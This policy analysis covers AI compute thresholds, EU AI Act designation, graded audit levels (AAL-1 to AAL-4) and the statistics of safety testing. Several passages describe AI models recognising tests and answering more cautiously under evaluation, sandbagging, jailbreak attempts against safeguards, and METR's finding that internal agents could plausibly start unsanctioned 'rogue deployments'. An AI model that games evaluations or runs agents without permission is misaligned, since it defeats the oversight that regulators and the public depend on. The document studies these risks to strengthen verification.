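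Training compute can overstate or understate a model's capability. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any previous model had used, yet assessments did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some people suspect that it lacked other companies' improvements in training methods. Epoch thinks OpenAI's small reasoning models, o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini, probably used less than 10^25 FLOP. If so, o1-mini fell below both the EU and US thresholds despite its strong results in coding and mathematics.

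Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, summarises work by Pistillo and Villalobos on four techniques that can produce a model with leading capabilities from less training compute than a threshold specifies:

- Fine-tuning: a developer starts with a smaller model that already exists and gives it further training.
- Reusing components: a developer builds parts of existing models into a new one, which then has less to learn.
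- Expansion: a developer enlarges a trained model instead of training a bigger one from the beginning.
- Computation at the time of use: a developer lets the finished model do far more work on each question than would normally be efficient.

Developers have good commercial reasons to use all of these, so a model below the threshold is not evidence of evasion. Whether the law covers a model made by fine-tuning, reuse or expansion depends largely on how it counts compute. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and another expands it with a further 3 × 10^24. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, but each company used less than 10^25. The law will cover the expanded model only if it adds up all the training behind the model instead of counting each company's share separately. The second company also needs to know how much compute the first one used, which is another reason to require every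 developer to state it.

Counting training computation more accurately cannot solve the problem of computation at the time of use, which involves no extra training. A system might answer the same question many times and choose the best answer, or write out a long chain of reasoning before it replies. Ansari argues that with enough of this extra work, a capability that would otherwise need 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24. This hundredfold saving is illustrative rather than measured. Heim and Koessler cite a much smaller gain of 5- to 20-fold for improvements after pretraining, and doubt that such improvements would let a model skip several generations.

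This difference greatly affects the choice of threshold. By Heim and Koessler's figures, a model trained with just under 10^25 FLOP could perform like one trained with 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP. By Ansari's, it could perform like one trained with 10^27 FLOP, more than the largest known training run. A regulator that accepted the lower range and wanted to cover every model that could match an unimproved one trained with 10^25 FLOP would need a threshold between 5 × 10^23 and 2 × 10^24 FLOP, which would bring in many more developers.

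Adding computation at the time of use to the training total would not help much, because the amount varies from one use to the next. One customer might spend a few cents on a question and another a thousand dollars on the same one. A regulator could instead require developers to run capability tests with a generous budget for each question and report how the score changes as the budget grows. If the score is still rising at the largest budget tested, the model can probably do more than the result suggests.

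Small open models raise a different problem. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) averaged the scores of more than 5,000 open models from a public leaderboard on six benchmarks. For each date, Puri took the models that had beaten a given average and found the size below which the smallest quarter of them fell. For an average of 35%, this size dropped about tenfold in a year. The finding applies to more than very weak models, since the best model on the leaderboard averaged only 52%. Puri acknowledges, however, that developers may have tuned some models to do well on the tests without making them much more useful.

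This study measured the size of models, not the compute used to train them. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.5 trillion tokens takes 6.3 × 10^23 FLOP, the same as training a model with 7 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. Models could therefore become ten times smaller with no fall in training compute. The study is better evidence that capable models are becoming easier to run on ordinary hardware than that they are falling below the compute thresholds in EU and US law.

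Puri also estimated the hardware needed for campaigns of disinformation, targeted email fraud, voice cloning and fake images, using models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. Ten Nvidia V100s, older chips that together cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would be more than enough for any of them. Puri simulated only the computing work, not whether the campaigns would succeed. The ordinary uses of AI in the comparison, such as spotting spam and predicting the shapes of proteins, needed more compute than the harmful campaigns did, so a compute limit low enough to stop the campaigns would first disrupt a lot of legitimate work. Other rules, such as laws against fraud, will have to deal with most of these harms.

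### Correcting individual cases in the EU

Article 51 of the AI Act (reproduced at ai-act-law.eu) makes the EU threshold only a presumption, so the Commission can correct mistakes on either side of it. Article 52 contains most of the procedure for doing so.

The provider first has to notify the Commission within the two-week deadline and send information showing that its model has met the threshold or will meet it. It can often do this before training starts. For example, a company that plans to train a model with 200 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens can calculate in advance that it will use about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. If a provider does not notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model when it finds out.

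When it notifies the Commission, the provider can argue that its model, as an exception, does not present systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. It has to support this with evidence, and if the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model stays in the top tier. Heim and Koessler approve of this procedure. They think a provider should be able to stop further assessments and drop existing precautions if its tests and risk assessments show that a model is not a systemic risk.

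Models that have fallen behind the leaders probably have the best chance. Heim and Koessler interpret high-impact capabilities as those of the most advanced models at any given time, and the Commission's 2024 document also refers to the most advanced models "at that point in time". A company that trains a mediocre model with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP could therefore use benchmark scores to show that the model is far behind the frontier. As the frontier moves further above 10^25 FLOP, more providers will be able to make this argument.

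Video generators will be harder cases. Epoch's list includes three, OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 and Veo 3. A provider could argue that a video generator cannot help anyone break into a computer network or make a weapon. The Commission could reply that convincing false footage can manipulate people on a large scale. A provider that relies on its safeguards faces a different difficulty, because the Commission will want to know whether users can remove them, especially if the weights are public.

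A threshold far below the frontier takes up a lot of staff time, even if the Commission eventually corrects every false alarm, because the AI Office has to decide each rebuttal. If 200 models, a number near the middle of the forecast range, were above the threshold at the end of 2028, and providers had contested half of them, the office would have had 100 cases to decide. At three weeks of an expert's time per case, that is nearly seven years of work for one person.

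The Commission has to act itself on a model below the threshold, sometimes after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel. Under Article 90, the panel can send an alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the top tier. The alert has to give the facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission then decides whether to investigate or designate the model, and does not have to follow the panel's view.

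The Commission must consider the criteria in Annex XIII when it designates a model. Besides size, training data, compute and reach, these include the kinds of input and output the model handles and its test results. The Commission can also consider the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. These criteria would help with a model like the mixture-of-experts example, which uses only 30% of the threshold compute. Its total size and test scores could show capabilities that the compute figure does not reflect.

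However, the legal test for designation is vague. The model must have capabilities or an impact "equivalent" to those of models with high-impact capabilities, and Heim and Koessler note that the Act does not define equivalence. If a small model matches the leaders in programming but trails them in everything else, the provider and the Commission could reasonably disagree about whether it is equivalent. The Commission would be in a stronger position if it published the tests and scores it intended to use before designating any model.

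A provider can ask the Commission to reassess a designation, but not until six months after the decision. The request must give objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since then, for example that newer models are now far more capable than the provider's own. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. The delay stops providers from repeatedly reopening the same argument, but six months is a long time in a field where a leading model can lose its lead within weeks.

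These procedures will probably correct false alarms more reliably than misses. A provider whose harmless model is placed in the top tier has evidence that the model is harmless and a financial reason to present it. If a dangerous model falls just below the threshold, its provider may have equally good evidence of the danger but a strong incentive not to disclose it. This is an argument for setting the threshold somewhat too low rather than too high, as long as the regulator has enough staff to handle the rebuttals.

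US state law does not offer the same opportunities for correction. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations is outside California's SB 53 even if tests show that it has dangerous capabilities, and a developer above 10^26 cannot leave the lower tier by showing that its model is harmless. Companies know exactly whether the law covers them, but the legislature would have to change the law to correct even one mistake.

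A regulator could improve on both systems by reviewing every model in a band below the threshold, for instance from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP. Developers in the band would have only the common duties, but an official would have to read each file and compare the test results with those of top-tier models. In the invented example of 200 models, the band contains 50, two of them dangerous. Reviewing one file a day would take 50 working days, whereas lowering the threshold to 10^24 FLOP would place 48 harmless models under the full top-tier duties. The review would find the two dangerous models only if the tests covered the right dangers, so the regulator should also examine a few models in the band with unremarkable scores.

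## Levels of verification, from self-declaration to continuous inspection

An official who reads a developer's file can spot a missing test or a weak argument, but cannot tell whether a reported score is genuine. Deeper checks can verify the score, but they cost more. An "independent audit" could mean a week of questioning a chatbot or several years inside the company's offices, so a law that requires one needs to specify how deep it must go.

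### The components of depth

The depth of a check depends on the checker's access, time, scope and independence, and on how much the checker takes on trust.

With black-box access, a checker can send questions to the model and read its answers, and sometimes the reasoning it writes out first. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words, and may let the checker fine-tune the model. White-box access covers everything, including the model's weights and internal calculations. Deeper access helps because nobody can try every possible question, and fine-tuning can bring out abilities that ordinary questions miss. It also creates risks for the developer. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that an evaluator could use next-word probabilities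 to work out details of the model's architecture, although they think controlled interfaces and on-site work can reduce the danger.

Checkers also need information about the model. A developer might disclose only which hazardous topics its training data included, also disclose how much hazardous material got past its filters, or let the checker search the data. Documents alone may not be enough. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko (*Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, 2026) that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none, and that auditors mainly need access to people.

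The EU's Code of Practice gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate length for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 had about a week. In three weeks or less, evaluators can usually run existing tests but not design new ones or repeat tests that went wrong. But developers may keep changing a model during a longer evaluation, so the version on sale may differ from the one evaluators examined.

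The scope of verification can range from one model to the whole company. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes audits of the model, of the systems around it (such as access controls and monitoring) and of governance, including who can stop a release. Audits of the model give the most direct evidence about dangerous capabilities, but they need scarce specialists, their findings go out of date fastest, and they cannot show whether someone could steal the weights.

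An evaluator's independence depends on more than money. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, accepts no payment for its assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but it still needs companies to cooperate. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR let each of the four participating companies withdraw silently before the company approved the use of its non-public information. METR also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

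Anyone who checks a developer's claims takes something on trust. An auditor who repeats a developer's test may have to trust that customers will get the model that was tested. Even if the auditor can confirm this, they may still have to trust that the company has no more dangerous model elsewhere.

### Light checks on a sample claim

Suppose a developer claims that "this model cannot help a novice make a pathogen". The claim is too vague to check because it doesn't specify how much training a novice has, whether "help" means more help than a search engine gives, or whether the model's safeguards are on. The most direct test would be to give one group of novices the model and another group a search engine, then compare how well they do on harmless laboratory tasks. Such trials are slow, so the developer instead asks the model 100 written questions about laboratory problems. The developer treats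 a score of 40 or more as a warning sign, and the model scores 18.

The lightest option is a signed self-declaration, in which a director states that the company ran the test and that the claim is true. This gives the regulator someone to hold responsible for a deliberate lie, but it doesn't verify the claim, which the director may sincerely believe even if it is wrong.

Next, an official reads the file and sees that the developer ran the test with the safeguards on and asked each question once. A low score under those conditions might mean that the model is weak in biology, or that it is strong in biology but refused to answer. The official can ask the developer which is true, but has to accept the answer unchecked.

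A careful reader can find bad reasoning in a developer's report, but is much less likely to find a false figure that fits the argument. For example, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report which argued that the company's models posed a very low catastrophic risk from automating research and development. Using the report and some non-public material, METR concluded that the report did not adequately support that argument.

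The reviewers' access and independence also matter. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied entirely on the company's internal report and described their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted the review but did neither. For an earlier review, METR (2025) received internal documents, sent the company written questions and interviewed key employees, which gave it more ways to notice inconsistencies.

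A stronger check is to repeat selected tests. The official gives the model 100 new questions of the same kind, and it answers 20 correctly, so the developer's score was probably genuine. But the model refuses 55, so the low score mostly reflects its safeguards, and someone who got past them might receive much more help.

Some repeat tests need no cooperation from the developer. METR has evaluated several Chinese models, including DeepSeek and Qwen models, without their developers' involvement. Testing a commercial product after release comes too late to stop the release. It is also less informative, because the product's safeguards can hide what the model could do without them, and usage limits may keep testers from repeating a test enough times.

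Repeating only a few tests leaves a good chance of missing a false result. If a developer has misreported one test out of six, an official who repeats two at random has a two in three chance of missing it.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four grades of audit, called AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which start roughly where these light checks stop. The grade shows how confident auditors are in their conclusion, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could in principle conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

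| Level | Length | What auditors can examine | Main methods | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through an API, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | Private tests, limited red-teaming, interviews with key staff | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of logs and training data; records of decisions and incidents | Repeating some of the company's own tests, extensive red-teaming, interviews across departments | $1 million or more |
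| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; internal communications about safety | Continuous monitoring, accounting for compute, reviewing major decisions as they happen | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus computing hardware and logs that reveal tampering | Tests on chips, surprise inspections, several independent teams, rewards for whistleblowers | Several million dollars a year |

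#### AAL-1

Auditors at this level can find dangerous capabilities that show up under standard tests, basic failures in safeguards, and obvious gaps between a company's policies and its documents. They largely trust what the company tells them. They are likely to miss capabilities that take skill to bring out, practices that differ from the documents, and anything the company deliberately hides. A typical conclusion would be that the auditors tested the system through an API for three weeks and found no evidence that it could reliably assist with new kinds of cyberattack.

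For the pathogen claim, the main gain is access to a "helpful-only" version of the model, which the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests. This version answers 52 of the 100 questions correctly, well above the developer's warning level. The original claim has therefore failed, and the developer replaces it with the narrower claim that a novice cannot get this help from the model while its safeguards are on.

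The auditors then try 300 times to get past the safeguards and fail each time. By a standard statistical rule, when none of *n* attempts succeeds, we can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below 3/*n*, which here is 1%. But the calculation covers only attempts like the ones they made, so a more inventive attacker might succeed much more often, and no number of failed attempts can prove that the model "cannot" help.

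#### AAL-2

Auditors at this level rely mainly on direct evidence rather than the company's statements. They can usually detect carelessness, selective reporting of favourable test results, and differences between policy and practice in the areas they examine. They also look for signs that a model is deliberately underperforming, and compare statistical patterns in its outputs to confirm that the model they audited is the one customers use. They might conclude that they reproduced the company's capability tests and that the company followed its release procedure.

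In the example, the auditors fine-tune the helpful-only version on ordinary biology textbooks, and its score rises from 52 to 61. They also find that the developer loosened its biology filter shortly before release because the filter was blocking students' homework questions. The developer's procedure required it to repeat the safety tests after such a change, but it didn't. When the auditors repeat their 300 attempts on the released version, 12 succeed. Every document the developer had given the AAL-1 auditors was accurate when they read it.

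AAL-2 auditors still assume that the records they sample are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving them. They could miss a skilled fraud, a long-running effort to conceal a problem, or an undisclosed training run.

#### AAL-3

At this level, auditors may look into any part of the company. They follow training, releases and exceptions to safety rules as they happen, and should detect most concealment. They might conclude that they had continuous sight of all major training runs and that no undisclosed run exceeded an agreed size.

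The claim is then extended from one model to the whole company. The auditors discover that 200 employees can use a research model with no biology filter. The model has never been released, so an audit of the public product would not have covered it. An employee or a thief who got into the company's network could misuse it.

AAL-3 auditors can rule out a large secret model much more confidently than a small one. They look for hidden models by comparing the computation the company's chips performed with the computation the company can account for. Suppose the chips performed 5 × 10^26 operations in a year and the records account for 4.6 × 10^26. The missing 4 × 10^25 would be enough to train a model at four times the EU threshold. To rule out a hidden model of 10^25 FLOP, the auditors would have to account for all but 2% of the total. A specialised biology model trained with 10^23 FLOP would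 use only 0.02% of the total, and ordinary errors could easily hide it.

They also have to trust their monitoring equipment. A company that compromised it, perhaps with help from others, might still deceive them. Brundage and colleagues accept that a very sceptical party would not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high.

#### AAL-4

At AAL-4, auditors assume that a wealthy and determined company may try to cheat. They use cryptographic records from the hardware to establish what the chips ran, and take apart sample chips to look for tampering. Separate teams check the same facts, inspectors arrive at short notice, and employees can earn a reward for reporting hidden computing power. Brundage and colleagues call this level "treaty-grade" because countries might need this much confidence to verify an agreement between them. Auditors might conclude, for example, that the company has complied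 with agreed limits on fine-tuning for dangerous capabilities, even allowing for attempts to evade the checks.

To check the pathogen claim, the auditors could now look for a secret copy of the model without its filter, or for a small run that trained the model on dangerous biology. A completely new method of evasion or an unknown flaw in the cryptography might still defeat them.

Even at AAL-4, if the 100 questions do not measure what a novice would need, auditors will have verified an irrelevant score with great certainty. They can design better tests, as Brundage and colleagues want them to, but how well a written test predicts work in a laboratory is a scientific question that auditors cannot answer through greater access.

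### Costs and readiness

Brundage and colleagues call their cost figures loose estimates with "very high uncertainty". Spending more on computing power for tests could cancel any savings from automation. Even the bottom of the AAL-1 range is around a hundred times the €2,880 that the ten-person chemicals firm in the earlier example would spend on its file. For a company that spends billions on training, several million dollars a year is a small expense, and the shortage of auditors and secure methods is a bigger obstacle.

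In January 2026 the paper described AAL-1 as achievable immediately and projected that AAL-2 would be ready by the middle of the year if companies and auditors invested in common methods and ways to protect trade secrets. It described AAL-3 as not yet feasible, or at least very difficult, and AAL-4 as infeasible. It tentatively projected AAL-3 for early 2027 and AAL-4 for late 2027, provided that significant investment began soon.

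Progress since then has mostly been in access and scope. In a pilot in February and March, METR assessed how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and a wide range of non-public information. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments" (groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission), but could not have made them very hard to shut down. The pilot was broader in scope than AAL-1, but one month is short by the standards of AAL-2. In its June progress report, METR (2026) argued that repeating such company-wide assessments looked much more promising for risks from misaligned AI than examining a single model at release.

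In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like" access. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, says that six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic compares the researchers to the examiners whom regulators place inside the largest banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's publications, but it can redact certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

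Access of this kind comes close to AAL-3, but the level's other requirements are further from being met: an engagement of several years, multiple accredited auditors, reliable accounting for compute, and an oversight body that receives unredacted reports. Ansari found that regulators cannot yet verify compute figures independently. Standards are also immature. Brundage, in *The Launch of AVERI*, a post introducing a new auditing research institute, calls the AI Evaluator Forum's first standard an early "bronze standard" and wants a more demanding one. Krywko reported in September that no standard yet defined what a rigorous audit entails. A regulator could test parts of AAL-3 at a willing company now, but making the whole level compulsory would be premature. AAL-4 is even further away because it requires trustworthy records from the hardware, which laptops and interviews cannot replace.

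Deep access also creates two problems that lighter checks mostly avoid. First, auditors who share an office with the staff may come to like them and find it harder to criticise the company. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, told Krywko that the arrangement was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Second, the public may not be able to see what convinced the auditors. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's, which is an improvement but makes METR's independence much more important.

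### Graded checks in computer security and medicine

The Common Criteria, an international standard for checking the security of computer products, has seven levels. At the lowest, EAL1, a laboratory tests whether the product's security functions work as described. By EAL4 it also examines the detailed design and some of the source code, and at EAL7 the developer must support the design with mathematical proofs. As with the AALs, a higher level means a more thorough examination but not necessarily a safer product.

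Buyers can easily miss this distinction. Microsoft obtained an EAL4 certificate for Windows 2000 in 2002, but the underlying requirements assumed that users were not hostile and that administrators managed the system well. The certificate was accurate but of limited use to anyone worried about determined attackers on the internet. An AI audit could similarly mislead people if a company advertised "AAL-2" without mentioning that the auditors had examined only one product. The level should therefore always appear next to the scope, model version and main assumptions.

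EU rules for medical devices match the checks to the product's risk. The maker of a class I device, such as an ordinary wheelchair, can usually declare for itself that the product complies. For higher classes, an approved private organisation called a notified body must examine the evidence. It can review a sample of the technical files for many medium-risk products, but must review the file for every class III device, such as a heart valve. It also audits the manufacturer at least once a year and makes an unannounced visit at least once every five years.

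The unannounced visits are a response to fraud by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse, which filled breast implants with unapproved industrial silicone for years while passing audits that the German certifier TÜV Rheinland had announced in advance. French inspectors discovered the silicone in 2010. Brundage and colleagues' scheme includes surprise inspections only at AAL-4, but they need no new technology, and a regulator could add them to AAL-2 audits. An auditor who arrived without warning and asked for last week's test logs would learn something that the developer might leave out of a prepared presentation.

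Other features transfer less well to foundation models. The class of a medical device depends heavily on its intended purpose, and a foundation model has no single purpose. A laboratory can test a computer's security functions against the specification engineers wrote for them, but nobody specifies how much biology a language model will learn from its training data. A Common Criteria evaluation can also take many months, and an AI developer may have replaced the model by then.

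Unlike a heart valve, a model can behave differently when an inspector is testing it. In August, according to Krywko, the non-profit laboratory Transluce reported that frontier models gave different answers depending on who appeared to be asking. The differences were small on average, but the models tended to be more cautious with AI company employees. Older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the person, but newer models' reasoning no longer does. An auditor working from a company laptop could therefore get unusually careful answers about pathogens, and should ask some of the same questions through an ordinary customer account.

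## Deciding how deeply to check each developer

A regulator with a limited number of experts must decide which level of verification each developer gets, and defend that decision to the developers assigned the expensive levels. Researchers have proposed starting points, but have mostly not explained how to move an individual developer to a higher or lower level.

### Existing proposals

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1, an audit that usually lasts a few weeks, as the minimum for all frontier AI. They set AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, which might mean those that, within the past year, produced a system within three months of the state of the art at the time. They don't give more specific rules because so many factors affect the choice, but they generally favor a higher level when people are more worried about the risk in question or the company has strong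 incentives to cut corners.

This proposal covers only general-purpose frontier systems, but Brundage and colleagues suggest that separate thresholds for particular risks could bring in dangerous specialised models.

*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), another study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposes a way to save money on testing. Every general-purpose model would first take cheap capability tests and short tests for manipulation and loss of control. A model that scored below a set threshold and showed no warning signs would normally be exempt from further safety testing. Models above the threshold, and any model intended for a sensitive use such as medical diagnosis, would also take the costly tests on dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks.

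The first round contains no weapons test, so a small biology model could drop out at this stage unless its developer had declared a sensitive use. Including a biology test in the common duties would close this gap.

Vanschoren's proposal determines which tests a model needs, while the proposal by Brundage and colleagues determines how much outsiders should take on trust when they read the results.

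### An assignment procedure

The procedure below is illustrative. It has six steps, each deeper than the one before, and omits AAL-4 because nobody can carry it out yet:

1. A director signs the file, and the regulator checks a random sample of developers.
2. An official reads the file.
3. An official also repeats selected tests.
4. Auditors carry out an AAL-1 audit.
5. Auditors carry out an AAL-2 audit.
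6. Auditors carry out an AAL-3 audit.

#### Start from the tier

A lower-tier developer starts at step 1, or at step 2 if its training compute is within a factor of ten of the threshold. A top-tier developer starts at step 4, and the most advanced ones start at step 5, as Brundage and colleagues recommend.

#### Raise the level for severe or irreversible harm

The regulator asks what would happen if the developer's main safety claim were false, and whether anyone could undo the harm. If the harm would be severe or irreversible, and the starting step does not already account for it, the developer moves up one step. If the harm would be irreversible, the check also has to finish before release.

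*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) uses a similar rule, though nobody has yet tested the framework in practice. A consequence gets stricter treatment if it is either severe or irreversible, and the developer cannot avoid this by pointing to its safeguards. This makes sense because the check is partly meant to establish whether those safeguards work.

Almost any general-purpose model could in theory contribute to something terrible, so the regulator should have some evidence of risk before raising the level of verification. The evidence could be a high score on a fixed test with the safeguards off, training data on a dangerous subject, or a very large number of users. The regulator should also consider how much the model adds to what people can already do with models that are free to download.

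The depth of checking should also depend on how a developer releases its model. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) estimate the expected harm from misuse by multiplying the number of attempts, the chance that each succeeds and the harm from each success. They then multiply the extra harm due to AI by a factor for the type of release. The factor is 1 for a public API, lower for restricted access and possibly higher for open weights. The values they use are their own illustrative estimates, and they found too little evidence to set a threshold for biological risks. Their reasoning supports deeper checks for open-weight developers, but nobody can yet calculate how much deeper.

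#### Raise the level for weak compliance or an incident

A developer moves up one step if, in the past two years, it skipped a required test, gave a false figure or failed to answer the regulator's questions. A serious incident triggers an immediate review of the claims it puts in doubt, and that review goes one step deeper than usual.

This could discourage developers from reporting incidents. To limit the problem, the regulator could end the extra scrutiny of developers that report promptly as soon as they have found and fixed the cause, and keep it in place for two years for developers that hide incidents.

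#### Lower the level for verified evidence

A claim moves down one step if an independent checker has already verified it for the same version of the model and nothing relevant has changed. Similarly, under the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), signatories will often need at least state-of-the-art methods, unless a less advanced one can conclusively rule out systemic risk.

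Verified evidence goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues want each certificate to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and to lapse or drop to a lower level when these change significantly. Under Srivastava's framework, every piece of evidence has an expiry date and a list of the components it depends on, so a change cancels only the evidence it affects. For example, a new filter would cancel earlier tests of refusals but not an inspection of who can copy the weights. The main difficulty is deciding how big a change has to be to count, and Brundage and colleagues say there is no consensus on this.

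The regulator should make these adjustments claim by claim. If it gave each developer a single score, excellent security could make up for doubtful biology tests. It should also record its reasons, let the developer respond, and set an expiry date for the decision.

### How many tests a claim needs

The number of tests depends on how rare a failure the regulator wants to exclude. Suppose a model gives harmful help in response to a fraction *p* of dangerous requests. One test has a probability of 1 − *p* of finding nothing wrong, so *n* independent tests all find nothing with a probability of (1 − *p*)^*n*. For 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, there must be enough tests to bring this probability down to 5%:

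n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For a failure rate of 1%, this is −2.996 divided by −0.01005, or 298.1, so the tester needs 299 tests without a failure. The last column below shows how long an expert would take to mark the answers at five minutes each.

| Failure rate to exclude | Tests with no failures | Marking time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 2.4 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 25 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 250 hours |
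| 0.01% | 29,956 | 2,500 hours |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 25,000 hours |

Excluding a failure rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many tests. For a rate of 0.01%, one person would need more than a year to mark the answers. Software can mark them much faster, but it makes mistakes. If it spots only 80% of harmful answers, the tester needs 373 clean results instead of 299 to exclude a rate of 1%.

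The 95% figure means that a model with a failure rate of 1% or more would pass all 299 tests at most 5% of the time, not that the model has a 95% chance of being safe. A developer could exploit this by repeating the whole set until the model passed every test. A model with a true failure rate of 1% would have about a 64% chance of doing so at least once in 20 attempts, so the regulator should require the developer to report every attempt.

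A regulator that is especially worried about missing a dangerous model needs stronger evidence. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, describes a regulator that thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. If it initially considers failure rates of 1% and 0.5% equally likely, it needs 915 clean tests before it should approve the model. If the two rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, it needs 9,204.

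Any failure also raises the number of tests needed. If one test fails, the tester needs 473 tests in total to support the claim that the failure rate is below 1%.

#### Choosing the failure rate

A low failure rate can still produce many failures if people use the model often. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), a study of AI agents, gives the example of a 0.5% failure rate over 1,000 unsupervised actions, which results in five expected failures and a 99.3% chance of at least one. The study recommends deciding how many failures the operator can accept over a given period, then calculating the required failure rate from that number. For instance, if people make 10,000 dangerous requests a year and the regulator will accept an average of one success, the rate has to be below 0.01%, and showing this takes 29,956 tests without a failure.

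Showing by sampling alone that failures are extremely rare takes an impractical number of tests. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that it takes about three billion runs without a failure to show a failure rate below one in a billion.

Better tests can help more than additional ones. In Kaur's illustrative example, an expert red-teaming campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models but only 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall ninefold, for example from 50:50 to 10:90. With a fixed list of questions, testers would need about 4,400 harmless answers to get as much evidence, if dangerous models gave harmful answers 0.1% of the time and acceptable ones half as often. However, testers can learn how often a campaign succeeds against dangerous models only by trying it on a model they know has the dangerous capability. Kaur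 found that AI laboratories often build such models but almost never report the result.

There is good reason to spend money on skilled testers and deeper access when the harm is rare and severe. A longer list of questions is more useful for common failures, such as wrong answers about consumer rights.

### When the test count misleads

The formula assumes that the tests are independent, but developers often write many versions of the same question. Kaur uses a standard correction for this. If each template produces ten questions and the results within a template have a correlation of 0.1, then 299 questions provide about as much information as 157 independent ones. The tester would need roughly 568 questions to match 299 independent ones. If an expert makes a hundred attempts to break a model and adapts each one to the model's last response, the attempts count as only one independent trial.

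The test questions also have to resemble the requests that people will make. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the prompts were over three times as similar to each other as to the queries. Because the queries were mostly ordinary use, the comparison doesn't show whether the prompts resemble real attacks, and Kaur knew of no large public collection of attacks that could be used to check.

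The most serious problem is a model that behaves differently under test. Suppose a model gives harmful help in response to 2% of dangerous requests from customers, but recognises 95% of tests and always refuses in them. It will fail only 0.1% of tests, so its chance of passing all 299 is about 74%, compared with about 0.2% for a model that behaves the same way in tests as with customers. A model that recognised every test could be dangerous and still pass any number of them.

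If a model can recognise tests, more tests of the same kind do little to help. The regulator needs evidence that doesn't depend on the model failing to recognise a test, such as records of real use or an examination of the model's internal calculations. Getting that evidence usually requires the company's cooperation, so a model that shows signs of recognising tests should move up at least one step.

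### A proposal for statistical certification

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, would make a statistical limit on failures a condition of approval. Their proposal has two stages:

1. A public authority sets the highest failure probability it will accept and the range of inputs that the certificate covers.
2. A tester runs the system on random variations of inputs from this range and calculates an upper limit on its failure rate. The system passes if the limit is no higher than the authority's figure.

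The test requires only black-box access, so the regulator could repeat it after each significant update without seeing the developer's trade secrets.

The second stage uses a method called RoMA. The tester takes an input that the system classifies correctly, makes many slightly altered copies, and records the system's highest confidence in any wrong answer for each copy. If these scores follow a normal distribution, the tester can use the distribution to estimate the probability of a failure too rare to appear in the sample. An extension called gRoMA averages the results for many inputs and adds a margin of error.

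Levy and Perl apply this to an automatic braking system as a proof of concept. The authority accepts one failure per billion operating hours and divides this allowance among hazards such as glare, a scratched lens and electronic noise, according to how often each occurs. They have not yet certified a real system this way.

The first stage would improve almost any regime. Today a developer often decides for itself what failure rate is acceptable, and a published threshold would let other people challenge that decision.

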